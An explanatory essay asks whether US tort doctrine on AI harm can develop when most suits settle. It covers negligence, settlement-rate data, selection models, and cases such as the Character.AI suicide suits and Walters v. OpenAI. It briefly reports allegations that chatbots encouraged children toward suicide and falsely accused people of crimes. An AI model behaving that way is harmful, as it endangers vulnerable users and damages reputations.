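# Will courts develop liability rules for AI harm if the major cases keep settling?

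## How injury lawsuits create rules of care, and what a settlement leaves undecided

In January 2026, Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed in principle to settle several lawsuits by families who blamed Character.AI's chatbots for their children's suicides or psychological harm. The companies disclosed no terms, and the court filings contain no admission of liability (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits*). The suits are ending without a judgment on how careful a chatbot developer has to be.

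Suits like these belong to tort law, which lets an injured person recover compensation from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. In the United States, judges make most tort law by deciding cases, and lawyers call the resulting body of rules doctrine. Legislatures can change it by statute, but where they have not, new rules come only from decided cases. A settlement ends a lawsuit by agreement before a court decides it, usually for a payment and without admission of fault, which leaves courts one fewer case in which to develop rules. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) lists settlement among the weaknesses of tort law as a way to govern AI, because most viable claims settle and doctrine may therefore grow too slowly to guide developers. The paper adds that the threat of long litigation and a costly settlement can itself change how a company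 behaves.

### Negligence and design defect

Negligence is the broadest tort, and the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan considers it the only one that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law (*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused an injury, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. A defendant breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, which is the level of precaution the law requires. For physical injury and property damage, a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who have no contract with it.

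The best-known attempt to define "reasonable" care more precisely comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944, the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a New York pier, drifted onto a tanker's propeller and sank with her cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the bargee, who looked after the barge, had gone ashore the evening before. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who skips a precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L.

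In an invented example, a safety test before release would cost an AI developer $2 million. Without the test, the model has a 1 percent chance of causing $500 million in injuries, and the test would reliably catch the fault. P times L is $5 million, more than the cost of the test, so skipping it is negligent. If the test would only lower the chance from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, it would save an expected $1 million, and the developer could skip it without negligence.

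Hand put no numbers into his own formula, and courts seldom have them. He reviewed more than a dozen earlier rulings on absent bargees and found no general rule in them. He then held only that this owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours in a crowded wartime harbor, and left open whether a bargee had to stay aboard at night. Courts often develop rules of care through narrow rulings like this one, and Hand had earlier rulings to draw on because the parties in those cases had not settled.

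A company accused of carelessness often replies that it did what everyone else in the business did. The classic answer is the Second Circuit's *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's opinions. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale blew up off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. Neither had a working radio receiver, so neither got the weather reports that had sent other tows into shelter. The court held the tugs liable. Whitney's teaching brief *The T.J. Hooper* reproduces the passage that made the case famous. Hand wrote that common practice is usually good evidence of prudence, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and "Courts must in the end say what is required."

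*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites the case as one where a court put reasonable practice above common practice. It argues from this that voluntary standards, such as the AI risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, could carry weight in a negligence suit. Hand found no real custom on radios, since one towing line supplied them and the others left it to their crews. The paper, by contrast, describes going without a radio as the common practice. Hand's sentence about a lagging industry went further than the case needed, but it has lasted, and the legal database Counsel Stack lists 250 later cases that cite the opinion. An AI developer cannot safely assume that matching its rivals' precautions is enough.

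A plaintiff can also sue under product liability, which makes a seller liable for injuries that a defective product causes. A design defect is a flaw in the product's plan, so every copy has it, unlike an error in making a single unit. States mostly use one of two tests for design defects. Some consider whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Others consider whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm at acceptable cost, which is close to Hand's comparison. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore describe product liability as partly strict, meaning that the seller pays even without carelessness, and partly much like negligence.

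### What each stage of a lawsuit leaves for later cases

A suit begins with a complaint, which sets out the plaintiff's factual allegations and legal claims. Other lawyers can copy a good complaint, but it decides nothing. The defendant often responds with a motion to dismiss (in California, a demurrer), a request to end the case early because the alleged facts, even if true, would not make the defendant liable. In a new field, the judge's order on that motion may be the first ruling. It can decide, for that case, whether a duty exists or whether a statute bars the claim, but not whether the defendant was careless, because the judge has not yet seen any evidence.

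When a trial judge allows a plaintiff's legal theory to proceed, an appeals court also tends to review it only years later, if at all. In federal court, a defendant who loses a motion to dismiss has no automatic right to appeal straight away, as the free-speech group FIRE notes on its case page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* A plaintiff whose whole case the judge throws out can appeal at once, so appeals courts tend to review rejected theories sooner.

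If the case survives, the two sides enter discovery, the exchange of documents and sworn testimony. Discovery makes no law, but it may reveal internal test results or staff warnings that help other plaintiffs and regulators, unless the judge keeps them sealed. The next stage is summary judgment, in which a judge can decide the case without a trial if no important fact is in dispute. This is the judge's first chance to write about precautions with the evidence in hand. If the case goes to trial, a jury usually says only whether the defendant is liable and for how much, without giving reasons. Its verdict binds only the parties, and a second jury may hear much the same evidence and decide the other way. Other companies learn something from the verdict about how much a claim could cost them, but not much about what precautions they should take.

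Binding rules come from appellate decisions. Judge Alex Kozinski explained in the Ninth Circuit's *Hart v. Massanari* (2001) that no federal trial court decision is binding precedent. The Supreme Court noted in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011) that a district judge's decision does not bind even the same judge in a different case. Such a ruling is only persuasive, so other courts may follow it but need not. A published appellate opinion is binding, and lower courts in the jurisdiction must follow it even if they think it wrong. In a federal appeals court, the first panel of judges to publish an opinion on an issue generally fixes the law for later panels too. Kozinski considered this a defect because the first case gets undue weight, however poorly the lawyers argued it. Federal appeals courts published only about 20 percent of their decisions when Kozinski wrote, so most appeals did not produce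 binding precedent.

Tort law is also state law. A federal court that hears a Florida injury claim has to apply Florida's rules as best it can work them out, and Florida's supreme court has final authority over those rules. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ considerably in how they treat AI developers. An appellate opinion would be a large step in the state that issued it, but would be persuasive rather than binding in other states.

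The parties can settle at any of these points, and the form they choose affects what outsiders learn. In a private settlement, the defendant typically pays, the plaintiff drops the suit, and a contract keeps the terms confidential. Other courts can normally still cite orders the judge has already issued, but no appeals court will review them. A class settlement resolves many people's claims in one suit, and a judge has to approve it, so its main terms are public. The judge checks that the deal is fair to the class members who did not negotiate it, but does not decide whether the defendant broke the law. A consent judgment (or consent order) is a settlement that a court or agency enters as its own order and can then enforce. It may describe precautions in detail, and competitors may copy them, but it binds only those who agreed to it, and no court has held that the law requires those precautions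 of anyone else.

### Five questions that courts have yet to settle

Injury claims against AI developers keep raising the same five legal questions, and a case adds to doctrine to the extent that a court answers them.

Product liability applies to an AI system only if the system counts as a product. If it is a service, the plaintiff generally has to prove carelessness. Ramakrishnan found that no state court has clearly resolved which category software belongs to. In May 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida allowed product claims against Character.AI so far as they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas it expressed. The internet-law scholar Eric Goldman, in the blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, called that distinction illusory because nobody can describe an app's defects without describing what the app does. Ramakrishnan worries that product liability,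 which applies to products that have been put on the market, would not cover harm from a model that its developer is still using internally or that someone has stolen.

The law may also protect the output. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits liability for speech, and the Florida judge said only that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. Goldman thought this plainly wrong and expected summary judgment or an appeal to test it, but the case settled first. Section 230, a 1996 statute, is a separate possible defense. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* explains that the statute prevents courts from holding an online service liable as the publisher or speaker of information that another person provided. That covers a forum that hosts a user's post. A chatbot composes its own sentences,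 though from patterns in other people's text and in reply to a user's prompt. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026) summarizes an article by the lawyer Graham Ryan, who predicts that courts will refuse immunity where the AI materially contributes to the content. One commentator pointed out to Fortune (2025) that Character.AI did not raise Section 230, which he read as a sign that the defense is weak. The judge therefore did not rule on it.

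The outer limits of a developer's duty are uncertain. Negligence law imposes a duty to avoid causing purely emotional or financial harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan argues that if a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim against anyone under current doctrine. He proposes that courts extend the duty to cases where a model does something that would be a tort or a crime if a person did it. Duties to people who never used the system are also disputed. In September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

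Developers most need to know which precautions are reasonable, but early rulings barely address that question. A judge can decide from the complaint alone whether a duty exists. Deciding whether reasonable care required an age check, longer testing or a cutoff when a user mentions suicide takes evidence of what each would have cost and prevented. Gathering that evidence is expensive for plaintiffs, and Ramakrishnan points out that the expense lowers the settlements they can expect. He proposes that in egregious cases, such as when a chatbot urges a child toward suicide, the plaintiff could reach the jury by showing how the model behaved, without further proof of what the developer did wrong. This would bring more cases to trial but do less to establish which safeguard the developer should have built.

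Causation is harder to prove when a person acts between the AI's output and the injury, as when a user harms himself or attacks someone else. The plaintiff must show that the injury would probably not have happened without the developer's failure, and that the person's act was not an "intervening cause" that relieves the developer of liability. The modern trend, van der Merwe and colleagues write, is to excuse defendants on this ground only if they could not have foreseen the misuse, and AI companies' public warnings about misuse make it harder for them to claim they could not. But courts apply foreseeability flexibly. Some have shielded gun manufacturers from liability even for misuse that anyone could foresee, partly because they thought such liability would be bad policy, and a court could take the same view of AI.

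## How many lawsuits settle, and which ones reach judgment

*Settlement as Construct* (Alexander, Dahlberg and Tucker, 2024) describes as litigation lore the figure lawyers often cite, that 95 percent of civil cases settle. The paper traces it to studies that counted every filed case that didn't go to trial as a settlement. If the figure held for suits against AI developers, courts would get few chances to rule on the developers' duties.

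Federal trial courts closed 407,379 civil cases in the year to September 2025, and only 1,681 of them reached trial. That share, 0.4 percent, was down from 4.3 percent in 1990, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken* (2025). The other 99.6 percent overstates the settlement rate because it includes cases that closed in other ways. Judges dismiss some cases, decide others at summary judgment, and enter default judgments against defendants who never respond. Some plaintiffs drop their cases. A judge may also transfer a case to another court, which closes it in the first court's records while the dispute continues.

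### Better counts of settlement

Eisenberg and Lanvers (2009), in *What is the Settlement Rate and Why Should We Care?*, studied about 3,300 federal cases from two districts, one in Pennsylvania and one in Georgia. They estimated that 66.9 percent settled in 2001–2002, and no reasonable way of counting brought the overall rate above 90 percent. The rate depended heavily on the kind of case. In the Pennsylvania district 87.2 percent of tort cases settled, while only 27.3 percent of constitutional tort cases (claims that officials violated someone's constitutional rights) settled in the Georgia district.

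Alexander and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, training a language model to label entries in the docket, the court's running log of each case, and applying it to 346,916 federal cases filed in 2016 and 2017. About 57 percent had a settlement or a voluntary dismissal by the plaintiff that covered all or part of the case. Adding the courts' own records raised the figure to 63 percent, while counting only entries that clearly showed agreement on both sides lowered it to 30 percent. The gap exists because a plaintiff who drops a suit may have taken a payment or may have lost hope, and the docket often gives no reason.

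Injury suits settle more often than most other lawsuits. Barkai and Kent, in *Let's Stop Spreading Rumors About Settlement and Litigation*, examined 4,000 docket sheets from Hawaii's state courts and found that 88 percent of tort cases settled, while the rate for most other civil cases was closer to 50 percent. The tort rate is almost the same as the Pennsylvania figure. So "95 percent" is wrong for lawsuits in general but not far off for injury suits, the kind that matters here.

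Judges sometimes issue rulings in cases that settle. In about 34,000 of the cases that Alexander and colleagues studied, the parties resolved some claims themselves while other claims or defendants left the case in another way. Of these cases, 41 percent included a dismissal on a motion and 18 percent included summary judgment. The paper also cites earlier research finding that many cases settle shortly after a judge denies a motion to dismiss or a motion for summary judgment. The Character.AI litigation followed this pattern.

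Rulings on motions are also far more common than trials. Of the cases recorded as ending in only one way, 5.8 percent ended on a motion to dismiss, 4.1 percent at summary judgment, and 0.4 percent at trial. Some of the dismissals concerned jurisdiction or the choice of court, so they added nothing to the law of negligence.

### Where the trials went

The legal scholar Marc Galanter found that the share of federal civil cases ending in trial fell from 11.5 percent in 1962 to 1.8 percent in 2002. Many people assumed that private settlements had replaced trials, which would mean that courts were deciding fewer and fewer cases. Hadfield (2004), in *Where have all the trials gone?*, tested that assumption using the codes that court clerks enter to record how cases end.

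She drew random samples of up to 400 cases for each of the most ambiguous codes and read the dockets. The codes turned out to be a poor guide. Of the cases that clerks had marked as judgments on a motion before trial, only 31 percent were rulings that finally decided the dispute. Another 28 percent were settlements, and a further 28 percent had not finally ended at all. Hadfield used these error rates to correct the figures for 2000 and then applied the same corrections to 1970. She looked at cases that both sides had contested to the end:

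| How contested cases ended | 1970 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement, including consent judgments | 78% | 72% |
| Ruling without a trial | 9% | 23% |
| Trial | 13% | 5% |

On these figures, rulings without trial had replaced trials, and settlement had become slightly less common. Hadfield called the result tentative because the 1970 dockets existed only on paper and she had not audited them. When she used the 1970 codes as recorded, the settlement rate hardly changed between the two years, and rulings without trial rose from 17 to 23 percent. Both versions contradict the idea that settlements had replaced trials.

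Rulings without trial matter for doctrine because, as Hadfield points out, they may be more likely than trial verdicts to produce a written, published opinion. But a ruling on a motion to dismiss comes too early to settle which precautions were reasonable.

Courts in many other countries decide a larger share of their cases than American courts do. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) puts the American settlement rate at around two-thirds and reports that the rate elsewhere is often 20 percent or lower, citing a 2022 comparison of the largest economies by Yun-chien Chang and Daniel Klerman. In Taiwan, fewer than 25 percent of cases settle, according to *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?* (Chang and Hubbard, 2018). Litigants there use lawyers much less often and have no broad right to discovery. England is closer to the American pattern, and *New Families of Legal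 Systems* (2024) reports that 3 percent of cases filed in England and Wales reach trial. Given the same number of lawsuits over AI harm, courts in some other countries should produce more judgments than American courts, though those judgments would not bind American courts.

### Why some disputes fail to settle

One appellate opinion can set a rule for a whole state, so it matters which cases get that far as well as how many. Because cases do not settle at random, those that reach judgment differ from disputes as a whole, which researchers call a selection effect. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) is the classic account.

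Their model starts from a bargaining condition that William Landes, Richard Posner and John Gould worked out in the early 1970s. Suppose a plaintiff who wins at trial receives damages J. The plaintiff estimates the chance of winning at Pp, and the defendant estimates it at Pd. Going to trial costs the plaintiff Cp and the defendant Cd. Settling costs them Sp and Sd, which are usually much smaller.

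The plaintiff expects a trial to bring in Pp × J, less the trial costs. A settlement has to match that and also cover the cost of settling, so the least the plaintiff will accept is

Pp × J − Cp + Sp.

The defendant expects a trial to cost Pd × J plus its own trial costs. It will pay anything up to that amount, less what it spends on settling:

Pd × J + Cd − Sd.

If the plaintiff's minimum is higher than the defendant's maximum, no payment suits both sides and the case goes to trial. Writing C for the two sides' trial costs together and S for their settlement costs together, this happens when

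Pp − Pd > (C − S) / J.

The left side is how far the parties disagree about the plaintiff's chances of winning, and the right side is what they would jointly save by settling, as a fraction of the damages.

Suppose a family sues a developer over a chatbot's advice, with $10 million at stake, joint trial costs of $2 million and joint settlement costs of $0.4 million. The threshold is the $1.6 million saved by settling divided by the $10 million at stake, or 0.16. If the family thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning and the developer thinks the family has a 50 percent chance, the gap is 0.10 and the case should settle. With costs split equally, the family will accept anything above $5.2 million and the developer will pay anything below $5.8 million. If the family instead puts its chance at 70 percent and the developer puts it at 45 percent, the gap is 0.25. The family then wants at least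 $6.2 million, the developer will pay at most $5.3 million, and the case goes to trial.

The condition implies that larger claims are harder to settle, unless costs grow proportionally. With $100 million at stake and the same costs, the threshold falls to 0.016, so even a small disagreement leads to trial. Leandra Lederman found some support for this in the US Tax Court, where cases with more money at stake were more likely to be tried. But the formula assumes that neither side minds risk. Chang and Hubbard note other economists' objection that people who dislike risk tend to settle when the stakes are high, because a trial is then a bigger gamble.

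It also implies that more cases should go to trial when the law is new. Lawyers valuing an ordinary car crash can look at what happened in many similar cases, so the two sides will usually reach similar estimates. The first lawyers to value a claim that a chatbot encouraged a suicide had no such record. They could reasonably disagree about unsettled legal questions, such as whether a chatbot is a product, and each disagreement can widen the gap between Pp and Pd. As courts answer these questions, the estimates should converge and more of the later cases should settle, so a new field of litigation should produce many of its rulings early.

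However, uncertainty leads to trial only if it causes the two sides to predict different outcomes. Suppose the family and the developer have no idea how a court will rule, and both put the family's chance of winning at 50 percent. Any payment between $4.2 million and $5.8 million would then suit them both. Every case could therefore settle even if the law were completely unsettled. The prediction of more trials assumes that each side is optimistic about its own chances, which is plausible in a new field but not guaranteed.

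Priest and Klein also explained which disputes cause the most disagreement. Klerman, Lee and Liu (2018), in *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, illustrate this with a car accident on a road with a 30-mile-per-hour limit, where a driver is liable if she was speeding. Each side estimates her speed from witnesses and physical evidence and may be wrong by five miles per hour. If she was driving at 50, one side may think 45 and the other 55, but they agree that she will lose, so they settle. If she was driving at 30, the plaintiff may think 35 and the driver 25, so each expects to win and they go to court.

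The same error in estimating the defendant's conduct matters much more near the legal line than far from it. In an example from Klerman and Lee, the defendant's estimate of its own conduct is one standard deviation (a usual measure of the size of errors) more favorable to itself than the plaintiff's estimate. When the plaintiff's estimate is exactly on the legal line, the two sides' predictions of the plaintiff's chance of winning differ by 34 percentage points. When it is two standard deviations from the line on the defendant's side, they differ by about 2 points.

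If this is right, the selection of cases for judgment partly helps the law develop. Negligence suits would reach judgment mainly when the defendant's care was close to the required level, which is where other companies most need to know how a court would rule. A developer that ignored an obvious danger would settle, and so would a plaintiff with a hopeless claim. Courts would write fewer opinions, but on hard questions.

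The model assumes that the parties will find a deal whenever one exists, although people who bluff can miss one. It also treats settlement and trial as the only outcomes, when many cases end on motions. Hadfield observes that a motion to dismiss works differently for the two sides, since a defendant that wins it ends the case, while a plaintiff who wins it only moves on to the next stage. A defendant can therefore ask for a ruling before paying for a trial and still settle if it loses. This helps explain how a field in which nearly every case settles can still build up a number of trial-court orders, most of them on whether the suit may go ahead.

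### When the defendant knows more than the plaintiff

In Priest and Klein's model, both sides are about equally well informed. But an AI developer may have internal test results and staff warnings that an injured family has never seen. Since the 1980s, economists have mostly preferred models of asymmetric information, in which one side knows how strong the case is and the other knows only how strong such cases generally are.

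In an invented example of such a model, half the developers that families sue were careless and would lose at trial 80 percent of the time, while the other half were careful and would lose 20 percent of the time. Damages are $10 million, a trial costs each side $1 million, and settling costs nothing. Each developer knows which kind it is, but the families cannot tell. A careless developer would pay up to $9 million to avoid trial, and a careful one up to $3 million.

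A family that demands $3 million will always get it. If it demands just under $9 million, a careless developer will pay, but a careful one will refuse and go to trial, where the family can expect $2 million in damages less $1 million in costs. The higher demand yields about $5 million on average, so it is the better choice. Because only the careful developers then go to trial, plaintiffs win 20 percent of trials, compared with the 50 percent they would have won if every case had been tried.

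The result is similar when the better-informed side makes the offer. In both versions, a trial becomes more likely as the defendant's case gets stronger. These models predict trials in cases that the informed side expects to win, including very one-sided ones, whereas Priest and Klein's model predicts trials in close cases.

This kind of selection would be worse for the law on AI harm. Judges would mostly see developers that had been reasonably careful, because careless ones would have settled. Their opinions would identify precautions that were good enough but would seldom describe conduct that fell short. Someone who read only the judgments might also conclude that developers rarely do anything wrong.

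Discovery should weaken this effect. Chang and Hubbard point out that broad American discovery should remove most of the difference in what the two sides know before trial. That happens only if the case lasts long enough, so a developer that settles at the start keeps its advantage in knowledge.

Klerman and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches by giving the two sides partly overlapping information. In most versions of their model, close cases still went to trial and extreme ones settled. But when one side could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, that side won more than half of the trials, because it had settled nearly all the cases it was likely to lose. They therefore advise caution in interpreting win rates. A side that wins most trials may have had only slightly better evidence in a set of close cases.

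### Comparing settled and tried cases

These models are hard to test because settlements are usually confidential. To test them directly, researchers have to find out who was at fault in cases that never reached judgment, and they have managed this only a few times.

Klerman and Lee consider a 2007 study of medical malpractice by David Studdert and Michelle Mello perhaps the best. Experts reviewed the files of both settled and tried claims and judged whether a medical error had occurred. Trials resolved 10 percent of the claims that involved an error and 23 percent of those that did not. This fits the prediction of asymmetric-information models that defendants who made a mistake are less likely to go to trial. *What We Know About Malpractice Settlements*, a review article, reports that all eight studies that sorted care into three grades of quality found a link between quality and the likelihood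 of a settlement payment. So malpractice settlements at least partly reflect fault, even though they produce no ruling.

Cases from thirteenth-century England provide a second test. Private individuals could bring criminal prosecutions and then settle them, but judges later stopped accepting the settlements and took jury verdicts in those cases too. *The Selection of 13th‐Century Disputes for Litigation* (Klerman 2012) uses these verdicts to compare settled and litigated cases directly. Klerman and Lee report that juries found 82 percent of defendants guilty in the litigated cases and 37 percent in the settled ones.

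The direction of the gap is puzzling. Klerman and Lee write elsewhere in the same essay that prosecutors in this study had a low win rate at trial, which does not fit with 82 percent. Klerman writes in his own abstract that the results are consistent with both asymmetric-information models and Priest and Klein's. Both statements would make more sense if the two percentages were swapped, so that guilty defendants settled more often, as careless doctors do. Either way, the settled cases were very different from the litigated ones.

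A third study, by Eric Helland, Klerman and Lee, found almost no selection. It used confidential closing statements from New York City cases in which the plaintiff's lawyer worked for a share of the winnings. The statements record the amount paid in each case, whether by settlement or after trial. The researchers multiplied the damages awarded at trial by the plaintiffs' overall chance of winning, and the result was almost identical to the settlements in both average and spread. High-value disputes were no more likely to settle than low-value ones. But these findings are about money, and settled and tried cases can be worth the same on average and still differ in how careful the defendants were.

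Klerman and Lee divide Priest and Klein's argument into five hypotheses, and these have fared very differently:

| Hypothesis | What it predicts | How it has held up |
|---|---|---|
| Trial selection | Tried cases are not a random sample of disputes | Well supported by theory and most evidence |
| Fifty-percent limit | Plaintiffs' win rate at trial approaches 50 percent as both sides predict outcomes more accurately | Proved within the model, but real courts are probably far from the limit |
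| Fifty-percent bias | The win rate at trial is closer to 50 percent than it would be if every dispute were tried | True only under some conditions |
| Asymmetric stakes | The side with more at stake wins more than half of trials | Proved within the model, with weak support in the data |
| No inferences | Win rates at trial reveal nothing about the law or the quality of cases | False under plausible conditions |

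*The Priest-Klein hypotheses* (Lee and Klerman 2016) supplied the proofs more than thirty years after the original article. The 50 percent prediction matters less than it once seemed to, partly because Priest and Klein made the mistake behind the 95 percent figure. They saw that about 1 percent of cases went to trial and inferred that the other 99 percent settled, which would have meant that the two sides nearly always predicted the outcome correctly. About a third of American cases don't settle, so the two sides must be a good deal worse at predicting outcomes than Priest and Klein thought.

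Priest and Klein's prediction still has some support. Joel Waldfogel found in 1995 that plaintiffs won close to half of trials in groups of cases where trials were rare, and that their win rate was further from half where trials were common. Chang and Hubbard tested the prediction on about half a million observations from Taiwan and found "strongly suggestive evidence" for it. They found less support for models in which only one side has private information. The malpractice evidence favors those models instead, so it is not clear which account would fit AI litigation better. From my reading of the malpractice result, I would expect the private-information models to fit better wherever the key facts are inside the company.

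The fifth hypothesis affects how to interpret a run of AI verdicts. Peter Siegelman and John Donohue expected workers to bring weaker discrimination suits during recessions, when new jobs are hard to find, and found that plaintiffs' win rate did fall then. So a change in the win rate can carry some information. Gelbach (2013), in *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate*, considers Klerman and Lee too optimistic about this. He argues that it is very hard to check whether the conditions they need hold, and proves that almost any win rate is possible even when both sides predict well. If developers won four out of five judgments, that alone would not show that the law favored them.

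### Defamation suits over AI output

Defamation suits, which claim that a false statement harmed someone's reputation, have already produced one judgment and one prominent settlement involving AI companies. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely told him that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon realized this was false and never published it. Walters sued in Georgia, where the trial judge refused to dismiss the case in 2024 but granted OpenAI summary judgment in May 2025.

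The judge held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position, who had seen OpenAI's warnings about errors, would not have taken the output as fact. She also found no recoverable damages. She wrote that Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have done differently, and she refused to treat releasing a chatbot that sometimes makes false statements as negligent in itself. The decision is one of the few in AI cases to rule on precautions, but it comes from a state trial court and binds no other judge.

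*Starbuck v. Meta* ended without a judgment. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued in April 2025, alleging that Meta's AI had falsely linked him to the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol and had kept making false claims after he complained. A Meta executive apologized publicly. The two sides settled that August, and Starbuck agreed to advise the company on political bias in its AI.

These two cases fit the asymmetric-information account quite well. OpenAI had a strong defense, since the one person who read the false statement had not believed it, and its case went to judgment. Meta settled with a plaintiff who said he had warned the company. But two cases can't prove selection, only illustrate it. Nobody outside the companies knows how their lawyers rated their chances, and Meta may have had other reasons to settle, such as concern about later suits.

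Two suits against Google had not reached judgment by the end of 2025. Starbuck sued in October 2025 over false statements that he attributes to Google's AI models. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued over an AI-generated search summary that wrongly said the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says it lost contracts because of the summary, which is the kind of financial loss that Walters could not show. Other developers would learn more from a ruling on whether Google took reasonable care than they did from the Walters decision, but a provable loss also gives Google more reason to settle.

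## Why a company that expects more lawsuits may pay to avoid a ruling

Google can expect more claims over AI output after the two it is defending now, and a ruling in either could change what the later ones cost. The bargaining condition in the previous section left out this effect because it assumed that both sides care only about the money in the current case. For a company that expects many similar cases, a ruling's effect on those cases may matter more than the money in the current one.

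### Playing for rules

Galanter, in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), divided litigants into repeat players and one-shotters. A repeat player, such as an insurance company or a prosecutor, has been through many similar cases and expects more. Its stake in any one case is small compared with its total wealth, and it has the resources to pursue its long-run interests. A one-shotter, such as the victim of a car accident, goes to court once or rarely, and the outcome may matter enormously. Galanter treated these as the two ends of a scale and described his essay as conjecture.

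Galanter listed several advantages of repeat players, such as writing the form contracts and being able to gamble on one case because they have many. The advantage that matters most for doctrine is that they can "play for rules." A lawsuit can produce a rule as well as a payment, but the one-shotter has no reason to care about the rule, since it will only affect other people's cases. The repeat player may give up money now to get a better rule or avoid a worse one. It should therefore settle the cases where it expects a bad rule, and fight or appeal the ones most likely to produce a good rule. Galanter expected precedent to favor repeat players as a result.

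His best illustration comes from Stewart Macaulay's study of car manufacturers and their dealers. The Good Faith Act let dealers sue manufacturers that had treated them unfairly. The manufacturers wanted courts to interpret the Act in a way that would guide their field staff, so it could make sense for them to spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case they could have settled for $10,000. They could settle cases where the facts favored the dealer and defend or appeal the others. Macaulay concluded that the net effect was a run of cases favorable to the manufacturers.

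William Landes and Richard Posner's *Adjudication as a Private Good* (1979) helps explain why plaintiffs accept such settlements. A court resolves a dispute and also produces a rule. The rule is a public good because anyone can use it without paying, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Suppose a ruling on suicide safeguards would be worth $50 million to later families and developers. The family whose case produced it would receive none of that, but would bear the delay and the risk of losing. If the company offers a fair price for the claim, the family has no financial reason to hold out for a ruling.

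Developers have a milder version of the same problem. If OpenAI won a favorable ruling, Google would benefit without paying for the litigation. But a large developer faces enough claims that it would get much of the benefit itself. Galanter also noted that repeat players should find it easier to act together because there are relatively few of them.

### Putting a price on the later claims

Suppose a family sues a developer for $10 million. Both sides think the family has a 50 percent chance of winning, a trial would cost each side $1 million, and settling would involve no legal costs. The family expects to gain $4 million from a trial (0.5 × $10 million − $1 million), and the company expects to lose $6 million (0.5 × $10 million + $1 million). Both would therefore do better to settle for any amount between $4 million and $6 million than to go to trial.

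Now suppose that many similar claims are waiting and that the result of this case will carry over to them. A loss would add $100 million to what the company pays on the later claims, and a win would save it $60 million. The family's minimum is still $4 million, but the most the company will pay is now

0.5 × (10 + 100) − 0.5 × 60 + 1 = $26 million.

The company would pay up to $26 million to settle a claim with an expected value of $5 million. Most of the difference is what it would pay to avoid a ruling. A lawyer who understands this can get the family far more than its claim is worth, but the settlement leaves later families without a rule.

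The same arithmetic can make a company insist on a trial. Let the family's chance be 20 percent, and let a win save the company $100 million. The company's maximum becomes

0.2 × (10 + 100) − 0.8 × 100 + 1 = −$57 million.

A negative maximum settlement payment means that somebody would have to pay the company $57 million before it would settle. The family would accept as little as $1 million, but the company will not pay even that.

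That second case changed two numbers at once. The table keeps the value of the later claims at $100 million for a loss and $60 million for a win, and changes only the family's chance:

| Family's chance of winning | Least the family will accept | Most the company will pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $6m | $60m | Settlement |
| 50% | $4m | $26m | Settlement |
| 40% | $3m | $9m | Settlement |
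| 30% | $2m | −$8m | Trial |
| 20% | $1m | −$25m | Trial |

Cases switch from trial to settlement when the plaintiff's chance of winning reaches about 36 percent. The two sides agree about the odds in every row, so the Priest-Klein condition, which requires disagreement for a trial, would predict five settlements. Here, the weak claims still go to trial, so the company wins most of the trials and the rulings favor defendants even if every judge is impartial.

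The example assumes that a loss at trial would cost the company $100 million later. But a verdict or a trial judge's order doesn't bind other courts, so the company would bear much of that cost only if an appeals court upheld the result. A company that loses at trial can still settle before the appeal, so going to trial is less risky than the formula implies.

The example also assumes that a settlement has no effect on later claims. But *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* (Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer, 1999) points out that a company that gives in too easily in one case may face higher demands in the next. If news of a large payment would attract further claims costing $15 million, the most the company would pay to settle falls from $26 million to $11 million. Keeping the payment secret would prevent some or all of those claims, so the company also has a reason to pay for confidentiality.

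Galanter gave two reasons not to expect companies to follow this logic exactly. First, the employees who decide whether to settle have their own careers to consider, and research on insurers found employees fighting large claims that the company would have done better to settle. Second, only a small share of lawsuits involve any disagreement about what the rule is. AI injury suits are unusual in this respect because many of the basic rules are still undecided.

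### Evidence that rulings lean towards defendants

Catherine Albiston looked for this effect in *The Rule of Law and the Litigation Process* (1999). She studied the Family and Medical Leave Act of 1993, which gives many American employees a right to unpaid leave, for example to care for a new baby or a seriously ill relative. Because the statute was new, she could examine how courts interpreted it from the first opinions onwards. She describes a paradox of "losing by winning," arguing that employees who use the law successfully are often missing from the record judges draw on because their disputes end without an opinion.

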